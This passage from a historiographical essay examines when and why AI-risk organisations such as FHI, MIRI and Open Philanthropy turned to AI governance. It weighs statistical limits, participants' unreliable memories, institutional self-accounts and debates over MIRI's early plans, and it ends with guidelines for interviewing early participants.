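The 4 per cent also depends on the choice of 2016 as the dividing line, which was made after seeing the numbers. Five years of data can be divided in four places. Even if nothing changed, the probability that at least one of those divisions would look this striking could be as high as 17 per cent.

Change-point detection is a family of statistical methods for this problem. In a simple version, the analyst fits one model in which the series behaves the same way throughout and another in which its level or trend changes at an unknown date. The analyst tries every possible date, keeps the one that fits best, and checks whether it improves the fit by more than such a search would by chance. The method needs a measure whose meaning stays the same, enough observations on both sides of any plausible break, and a reasonable account of how much the numbers vary from year to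 year.

Suppose governance research doubled from four papers a year to eight, and we knew when. Two years of data on each side of that date would give 8 papers and 16, and a constant rate would produce a rise at least that large 8 per cent of the time. Five years on each side would give 20 and 40, and that chance would fall below 1 per cent. Ten years of consistent data could therefore rule out a constant rate.

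But they could not rule out steady growth. Papers that increase by about 15 per cent every year double over five years, so their five-year totals could also be 20 and 40 without any break. To test whether there was no turn, an analyst has to compare a steady trend with one that changes, which means estimating four quantities: a starting level, a growth rate, and the date and size of the change. The timeline offers five yearly totals, for 2013–17, and Riedel and Deibel's main count also has five, so almost any curve with a bend would fit either set. Riedel and Deibel's totals also all come after the earliest plausible dates for the turn.

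Counting by month would add data points without adding papers. At four papers a year, most months would have none, and the months in which papers appeared would depend on journals and conference deadlines.

A break in the governance series could reflect a change across the whole field. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of 172 papers on giving machines human values, dates the start of serious publishing on that technical subject to around 2015. Juric and colleagues also found a significant increase in AI safety research from 2015. If governance papers took off that year too, it would suggest something had drawn people to AI risk in general. To find a turn towards governance in particular, an analyst would need to compare the governance series with a technical series collected in the same way and look for a date when their trends diverged.

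Even a clear result probably couldn't show which explanation is right, because the possible causes are only months apart and a paper can take three years to get from first draft to journal. A change in the trend in 2017 might reflect decisions made in 2014 or 2016. A better series would have to start around 2005, classify each text by its argument instead of its label, and date it by its earliest known draft.

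## How far can participants' later accounts be trusted?

Counts of papers, grants and staff cannot show why anyone took up governance, so the obvious step is to ask the people who did. Their later accounts are fairly reliable about who did the work and where, but less reliable about dates. Their explanations of why things happened are the hardest to check.

### Remembering a strategy

For *The Past Is the Past or Is It* (1992), Golden asked chief executives to describe their firms' current strategies, then asked them two years later what those strategies had been. In 58 per cent of cases, the recollection disagreed with the earlier report, which Golden had validated. The errors seemed systematic. Golden suggested that the executives had forgotten, or that they wanted their past decisions to look good.

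Two years is a short delay compared with those in participants' accounts of AI governance. Sandberg described the 2017 launch of FHI's governance programme seven years later, and MIRI's leadership described its 2013 change of strategy eleven years later.

Miller, Cardinal and Glick (1997) re-examined Golden's study in *Retrospective reports in organizational research* and were less pessimistic. They thought researchers could use recollections if the measure used to collect them was reliable, meaning people would give the same answer if asked again, and valid, meaning it measured what it was supposed to.

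Vague questions can produce inconsistent answers that look like faulty memory. Suppose executives choose between four descriptions of strategy that are so vague that each answer is right only 60 per cent of the time, with wrong answers spread evenly across the other three. Even with a perfect memory, an executive's two answers would match only 41 per cent of the time (36 per cent from being right twice and 5 per cent from making the same mistake twice). They would differ 59 per cent of the time, which is almost exactly Golden's figure. But Golden had validated the first set of answers. If those were all correct, the vague descriptions would produce only 40 per cent disagreement, and forgetting or self-flattery would have to explain the rest of the disagreement Golden found.

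Golden (1997), in *Further remarks on retrospective accounts in organizational and strategic management research*, replied that Miller and colleagues had not fully represented important aspects of the original study. Golden also doubted that the study had discouraged researchers from using recollections, though it had perhaps made them more careful.

"When did you start to focus on governance?" is a vague question, because governance can mean a treaty, a laboratory's internal rules or a seat on a board. Someone with an excellent memory could answer 2013 one day and 2016 another, depending on which meaning they had in mind. Some of the disagreement between participants is therefore about what "governance" means, and better memories would not remove it.

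### Remembering a change of mind

Opinions are harder to remember than events. In an experiment published in 1973, the psychologists George Goethals and Richard Reckman asked American high school students what they thought of busing children to schools outside their neighbourhoods for racial integration. The students later discussed busing in small groups, where someone briefed by the researchers argued persuasively against their view. Many changed their minds. When the researchers asked them to recall their original answers, they tended to give something close to their new opinion, even though they knew the researchers could check.

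If people in the AI-risk community remember in the same way, interviews will miss some of those who switched. A researcher who gave up the small-team scenario in 2016 may now sincerely remember having always doubted it. The interviewer would record them as a long-standing sceptic, making the history look more like steady growth than it was. Staff lists also tend to miss people who changed their minds without changing jobs, so combining them with interviews would not correct the error.

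Hindsight can also distort people's memories of what they expected. Before President Nixon visited Beijing and Moscow in 1972, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the chances of various outcomes, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao Zedong. Later they asked the students to recall their estimates. When students believed an event had happened, they tended to remember giving it a higher chance than they actually had.

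People's memories of what they thought about compute could easily contain this kind of error, because it is now well known how much the leading AI systems need. Someone who in 2015 saw a one-in-five chance that only large companies could afford to build AGI might now remember thinking it likely. Sutskever's emails to Musk are valuable partly because hindsight cannot have changed what he wrote.

People don't always project their present views onto the past, though. In a survey of government purchasing staff about a reform of their work, 36 per cent of those who supported the reform said they had been sceptical at first, and another 19 per cent remembered mixed feelings. These answers show that people can be aware of having changed their minds, but they don't prove that the staff remembered correctly.

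People in the AI-risk community might even exaggerate how suddenly their views changed. Many of them admire people who change their minds in response to arguments, so they may prefer to tell a story with a clear turning point, such as reading a particular book, over one about a slow drift through conversations and job offers.

### FHI tells its story twice

Insiders wrote two long histories of FHI for different readers. The University of Oxford wrote one for the 2021 research assessment, whose grades help decide British universities' funding. Sandberg wrote the other in 2024, after the institute had closed and could no longer win grades or grants.

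The University of Oxford had to show that its research had changed something outside universities, and it based its case on *Superintelligence*. It wrote that the book had reached more than seven million people. The supporting figures are 4.8 million views of a talk by Bostrom on the TED website and 2.2 million on YouTube. These figures count views of the talk, including repeat views by the same person, and not readers of the book. The book sold over 250,000 copies.

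Oxford also credited the book with developing the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a machine could combine almost any level of intelligence with almost any goal. Sandberg cites a 2012 paper by Bostrom and a 2013 paper by Armstrong for the thesis. Oxford listed only research from 2013 onwards, which excluded Bostrom's paper. It also said the book had brought international races to build AI to political scientists' attention, but its six references did not include FHI's own race model from the year before. The assessors needed a before and an after, which a book published in July 2014 provided more clearly than a series of technical reports.

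A historian who relied on this document would overestimate the break in 2014. But the document gives less support than one might expect to the idea that *Superintelligence* caused the turn to governance, because Oxford wrote that the book had led to more funding and interest in *technical* AI safety.

The two FHI accounts can be compared with other evidence, claim by claim:

| Later claim | Question | What other evidence shows |
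|---|---|---|
| Dafoe led the governance programme (Sandberg, University of Oxford) | Who | Grants and the programme's own agenda agree |
| The programme was at FHI in Oxford (both) | Where | Job adverts agree, although some of its work had begun at Yale |
| The first research agenda came out in 2017 (Sandberg) | When | His own footnote dates it to 2018 |
| The governance centre started in 2018 (University of Oxford) | When | FHI was advertising a governance internship by the end of 2017 |
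| FHI took up governance because a technical solution might not be enough (Sandberg) | Why | FHI's race model had implied this in 2013, but the 2015 grant application gave another reason |

GovAI gives its own starting date as 2016, when its work began at Yale, so the group now has three starting dates. Each is defensible, because GovAI counts from when its people began the work, Sandberg from the start of the programme, and Oxford from about the time Dafoe's employment there formally began. People who remembered everything correctly could therefore give an interviewer any of the three dates.

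The way histories group events can also mislead readers about dates. Sandberg writes that FHI did more policy work in the years just before the pandemic, and lists appearances before the British Parliament and the United Nations. But his caption to a photograph of Bostrom at the United Nations is dated 7 October 2015. Owen Cotton-Barratt, whom he also lists, gave evidence to a House of Commons committee on 24 March 2016, according to Oxford. Readers who relied on Sandberg's narrative would date both events two or three years too late, and would miss that Bostrom, FHI's director, was speaking to diplomats about AI two months before the institute advertised for a policy researcher.

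At least one of the mistakes weakens the institute's case. Sandberg says that FHI noticed the danger of races early, but he cites the race model by its 2016 journal publication. FHI had released it in 2013, and the earlier date would have supported his claim better. The mistake looks like ordinary carelessness about dates, and it makes deliberate exaggeration a less likely explanation for the others.

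### Why did FHI take up governance?

Sandberg gives two reasons. It became "increasingly clear" that people might solve the technical problem and still fail to develop and use AI safely. And as deep learning advanced, the likely form of powerful AI became easier to see, which made questions about governing it more urgent.

Sandberg gives no date or meeting for either reason, and he names nobody whom either persuaded. The first was not invented in 2024, since a race model in which careful teams lose to reckless ones already contained the same idea. But if FHI's researchers understood this in 2013, it cannot by itself explain why they waited until 2015 to apply for a policy centre. Something else must have changed. It could be Sandberg's second reason, or FLI's call for proposals, which he mentions only as a source of money.

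He is more precise about funding. He writes that FHI's income rose substantially after the success of *Superintelligence*, but by his own figures, its yearly income had already more than tripled before the book came out. The Oxford Martin School, its main early supporter, gave £1.3 million for 2006–12, or about £0.2 million a year. For 2012–14 the school gave £1.2 million and a private donor added £225,000, which makes nearly £0.5 million a year. The reinsurance company Amlin contributed another £0.9 million over 2013–16.

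The comparison exaggerates the early growth, because Sandberg's list omits the European Union's payments for a project on human enhancement in 2006–08. Much larger sums also came later, above all the £13.3 million of 2018. Still, the phrase "after the success of *Superintelligence*" makes a rise in funding that had already begun sound like a result of the book.

Sandberg recalls that staff had to research less relevant topics to pay the bills, and an online comment he quotes supports this. Its writer, posting while FHI was still short of money, complained that "we have to chase academic funding pots". The comment is better evidence than Sandberg's memory because nobody yet knew that large donations would arrive. But the writer also worried that private donors would hold the less relevant work against FHI, and so had a reason to blame the lack of money.

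### Open Philanthropy's debt to a book

Oxford's assessors received three pieces of evidence on Open Philanthropy's change of view. The first was the August 2015 report on AI risk, which recommended *Superintelligence* and cited Bostrom's work throughout. The second was Karnofsky's September 2016 account, which named the book as one of the things that had convinced him. The third was an October 2020 email from a programme officer, who called FHI an "invaluable pioneer and thought partner" and said that Bostrom's work had directly informed decisions.

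Karnofsky's 2016 account deserves more weight than the email. He wrote it about eighteen months after Open Philanthropy had made AI risk a priority, a shorter gap than in Golden's study, and he was describing his own change of mind. The officer wrote five and a half years after the decision, in a testimonial for an institute that Open Philanthropy funded. A donor has little need to please the people it funds, but writing a testimonial still encourages generosity.

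In January 2014, before *Superintelligence* was published, Karnofsky was already telling Yudkowsky that existential risks were a great opportunity for donors, so the book cannot have given him that idea. It may have persuaded him that AI was the right risk to start with, or given him arguments for a view he was already forming. The 2020 email also credits Bostrom's 2003 work on astronomical waste, the vast future value that humanity could lose by delay or extinction. By this account, several of Bostrom's works influenced the donor, and *Superintelligence* was not necessarily the most important just because its date is convenient.

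None of the three documents shows that the book turned Karnofsky towards governance in particular. In 2015 and 2016 he wrote about neglect, rivalry between nations and the danger of bad regulation. A later account of his reasons would be more useful if it included details he had no cause to mention at the time, such as the hope of gaining influence through OpenAI's board. Even then, he could get dates wrong, as he did with the OpenAI grant.

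### What had MIRI planned to do?

In January 2024 MIRI's new chief executive published a short history of its strategy. MIRI began in 2000 by trying to bring about superhuman AI as fast as possible, and turned to safety around 2003, after Yudkowsky realised that greater intelligence need not bring greater morality. It concentrated on building communities from about 2006 to 2012, on mathematical research from 2013, and on a programme with more engineering from 2017 to 2020. In 2023 it made policy and public communication its priorities.

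This agrees with the documents from 2013 and 2014, in which MIRI moved away from strategy and outreach. It also means that MIRI, the organisation most closely associated with the small-team scenario, took up governance several years after Oxford did. Its stated reasons were that it had lost hope in a technical solution arriving in time, that recent AI systems had impressed some of its staff more than they expected, and that the public and politicians had listened better than expected. They did not include the cost of compute. The 2024 document is close to a record from the time for these reasons, but it is a recollection of what MIRI wanted in 2013, and anyone citing it should keep the two apart.

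The history is vague about how MIRI meant to achieve its aim. It describes that aim throughout as ensuring that the long-term future goes well, which is compatible with building a powerful AI, advising others who build one, or trying to stop everyone from building one. People who knew MIRI well came to argue at length about whether it had meant to build one itself.

*Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (Wei Dai, 2025) criticised what Dai took to be MIRI's plan as of about 2013. The first version described the plan as building a Friendly AI "to take over the world". After a discussion with two readers, Dai changed this to a "world-altering" Friendly AI. Dai also took the post down for a time to look for more evidence, and remarked that what had been common knowledge twelve years earlier now needed "hard-to-find evidence to establish".

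One of the two had spent several hours a week with MIRI researchers for about ten years. As that reader remembered it, MIRI had always wanted to make progress on the technical problem, build a field that could help, and improve the judgement of the people who would make the big decisions. Another participant recalled conversations at MIRI about a "pivotal act", a single use of AI large enough to remove the danger from other AI projects, such as melting all the world's graphics processors. Someone else pointed to a video from 2011 or earlier in which Yudkowsky said that somebody had to build a Friendly AI and that this "someone" was MIRI.

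These memories are compatible. Muehlhauser explained in June 2013 that he and Yudkowsky had compromised over MIRI's new bylaws. MIRI would do research, raise awareness, advise others and, "as necessary", build a safe superhuman AI itself. Muehlhauser hoped the last part would never be necessary, while Yudkowsky usually talked as if MIRI or something very like it would do the job. People could therefore honestly remember different plans, depending on which of the two they mostly spoke to. The reader with ten years of contact reread the old discussions and became more convinced that people at the time had seriously debated building such an AI.

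The date when MIRI gave up this ambition matters more to explaining the governance turn than the wording does. If the compute explanation is right, people abandoned the small-team scenario once they saw how much hardware AGI would take, and then looked to institutions. One participant in the argument thought that MIRI had switched from designing an AI that would shape the whole future to designing a limited one for a pivotal act. The participant placed the switch around 2016 but wasn't confident of the year, and said that staff had realised that deep learning might produce AGI by fairly brute-force methods and that less time remained. MIRI's public statement of 2017 confirms the shorter timelines. But on this account MIRI responded with a less ambitious technical plan, and turned to outreach only about five years later.

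Others give different dates. In *What just happened a retrospective of AI alignment*, a reader asked for a source for the claim that MIRI was still pursuing its old plan in 2016. The person who made the claim cited the plan from about 2013, the lack of a clear retraction, and a conversation with someone who worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017. The first two cannot show what MIRI intended in 2016, because organisations seldom announce that they have dropped a plan, and the third is second-hand. The former employee was also one of the two readers who discussed the wording of Dai's post, so the two online arguments should not count as separate sources.

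A participant in the first argument tried to settle the date with an AI research tool, which produced a timeline that put MIRI's change in 2014 or 2015. The timeline's best evidence, presented as conclusive, was a web page about limited, "task-directed" AGI that Yudkowsky created on 9 June 2015. The page proves that he had written the idea down by that day, but he could have made it central to MIRI's plans a year earlier or a year later, or seen it at the time as one option among several.

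The timeline is also partly circular. The participant had given the tool the post and its comments as a starting point, and the output cites recollections from those comments as confirmation. The timeline is therefore not a fully independent check on participants' memories. It also names *Superintelligence* as the likely trigger for the change, based on the use of Bostrom's vocabulary on Yudkowsky's page.

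### One commenter checks

Few people check their memories against the record, but a critic of MIRI did so in the comments on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*. The critic had written that in 2015 or 2016, when deep learning was already well established, Yudkowsky still expected older, rule-based methods to lead to AGI. This claim rested partly on memories of Facebook exchanges with Yudkowsky and another member of staff between 2016 and 2018. In January 2026 the critic found the old messages, saw that some important details had been wrong, and asked readers to treat the recollections as "unreliable memory".

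A MIRI employee had meanwhile remembered Yudkowsky differently, as fairly agnostic about the route to AGI for as long as the employee had known him. Each person's memory supported their own side of the argument, the critic's that MIRI had failed to learn from events and the employee's that there had been little to learn. Only the critic is known to have checked, so this case does not show that critics have worse memories.

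Although the exchanges did take place, the critic got important details of them wrong within ten years. Memory for people is usually the most reliable kind, but it has limits too. In one photograph caption, Sandberg names seven people at a meeting and puts question marks for the eighth.

### An account from outside

In 2024 Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues published *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a study of the field by outside researchers. They argued that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the long-term future had merged into a single community, whose ways of recruiting members and producing knowledge reinforced each other. They analysed how this happens in web forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions.

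An outsider has no old strategy to defend and may notice things that members take for granted. For example, if a careers organisation, a forum and a funder all recommend the same reading, members may think they reached their views independently when they had little chance of reaching different ones. Ten people from such a community may therefore be repeating one explanation when they recall what happened.

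But the study's findings also depend on which four places it examined. Forums and competitions leave plenty of public text, while the first decisions to hire policy staff were made in conversations that leave very little, such as those between a donor and an institute's director. None of the four places is in government or governance research. The study is therefore better evidence of how the community sustained its beliefs than of why part of it took up politics in 2015 or 2016.

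Outsiders' accounts can be wrong too. They often take their chronology from insiders' essays and repeat the mistakes. Scholars with no connection to MIRI have given the wrong year for its change of name, and others have misdated *Superintelligence*. Being an outsider helps more in judging motives than in establishing plain facts, since participants at least know which facts to look for.

### What only insiders know

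Documents are selective too. Speakers at EGOS (2014), a conference on the study of organisations, pointed out that people choose what to record, and that minutes may list the main points without the discussion that explains them. They recommended supplementing archival records with newspapers, interviews and memoirs. They also reported the historian's opposite worry, that an interviewer who has not consulted the archive will find it easy to take people at their word.

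FHI's early work on AI shows why both are necessary. Sandberg dates the start of its move towards AI to a January 2011 conference where Demis Hassabis, who had just co-founded DeepMind, gave a talk. He says attendees could also read an early manuscript of *Superintelligence*, nearly three years before Muehlhauser's reading group used a near-complete draft and three and a half years before publication. A video of the talk exists, but a historian who began with the public debate in 2014 might never have thought to look for it. Sandberg also says that an internal study group discussed the book as Bostrom wrote it, which led to several papers. Nobody appears to have published a record of those discussions, so the members' memories may be the only evidence of what was said.

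The gap is larger at MIRI, which kept most of its new research private for several years from 2018. The reader who had known its staff for ten years admitted to understanding that period much less well. If any of its researchers considered approaching governments then, we could learn of it only from them.

Some accounts are also more credible because they embarrass the person giving them. MIRI has said that its original belief in the kindness of intelligent machines was completely wrong and that its 2017 research programme had largely failed by 2020. The employee who answered critics in the comments on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* said that an ambitious research push in 2020 and 2021 had produced "(essentially) nothing". But MIRI had begun its programme in 2017 and reported its failure in December 2020. If the employee meant that programme, they were right about the embarrassing failure but dated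 the programme too late.

Admissions like these deserve some extra trust, but admitting that an old plan failed can help justify a new one. MIRI wanted support for policy work in 2024, and the failure of technical research was a good argument for it. Similarly, Sandberg admits that FHI wasted effort on less relevant topics, but he blames a shortage of money for that and the university's philosophy faculty for FHI's decline. He may be right on both counts, but it would be worth hearing the faculty's account before treating his as settled.

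### How to ask

In *Retrospective reports of strategic‐level managers*, Huber and Power (1985) complained that researchers often relied on managers' memories but had rarely examined the method critically. They proposed guidelines for getting more accurate answers. The cases from FHI, MIRI and Open Philanthropy suggest some practical rules for interviewing the people who first worked on AI governance.

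- **Ask about a decision before asking about a reason.** "Who was in the room when FHI decided to advertise for a policy researcher?" has an answer that others can confirm. "Why did FHI turn to governance?" invites a summary that the person may have given many times.

- **Collect the memory first and show the document afterwards.** An interviewer who opens with the 2015 advert will hear an account that fits the advert. If the person remembers freely and then reads it, the interviewer learns two things: what they recalled unaided, and which parts they want to revise.

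- **Use landmarks for dates, and choose dull ones.** People may not know the month of a conversation but can say whether it came before a change of job or office. AlphaGo's victory would be a poor landmark, because asking whether a decision came before or after it suggests that the victory mattered.

- **Include a few questions with known answers.** If someone misplaces the FLI grants and OpenAI's founding by a year, their date for an unrecorded meeting is probably no better. Since the likely causes of the turn are only months apart, such a witness cannot help to put them in order, however well they remember the arguments.

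- **Ask what they expected at the time, and what they did about it.** A person who says that they foresaw the importance of compute in 2015 may have written a forecast, turned down a job or recommended a grant on that basis. If they did none of these things, they may still be right, but hindsight becomes more likely.

- **Let people say that they don't remember.** Somebody who feels obliged to answer will often supply the most reasonable explanation available, and by now that explanation will resemble everybody else's.

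- **Interview people separately, and ask what they have read.** A former employee who has just been through an online argument about MIRI's plans will remember the argument as well as the plans. The interviewer should also look for people who left early, failed to get a grant or decided against governance, since they have less reason to repeat the story told by those who stayed.

- **Put the important question twice, in different words and some weeks apart.** This is the cheapest way to meet the objection that Miller and colleagues raised. If a participant names money the first time and *Superintelligence* the second, then the difference between that participant and a colleague may mean very little.

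Interviewers should publish the date and questions of each interview, and the full transcript if the participant agrees. Most of the early participants are still alive, and some still have their old emails.
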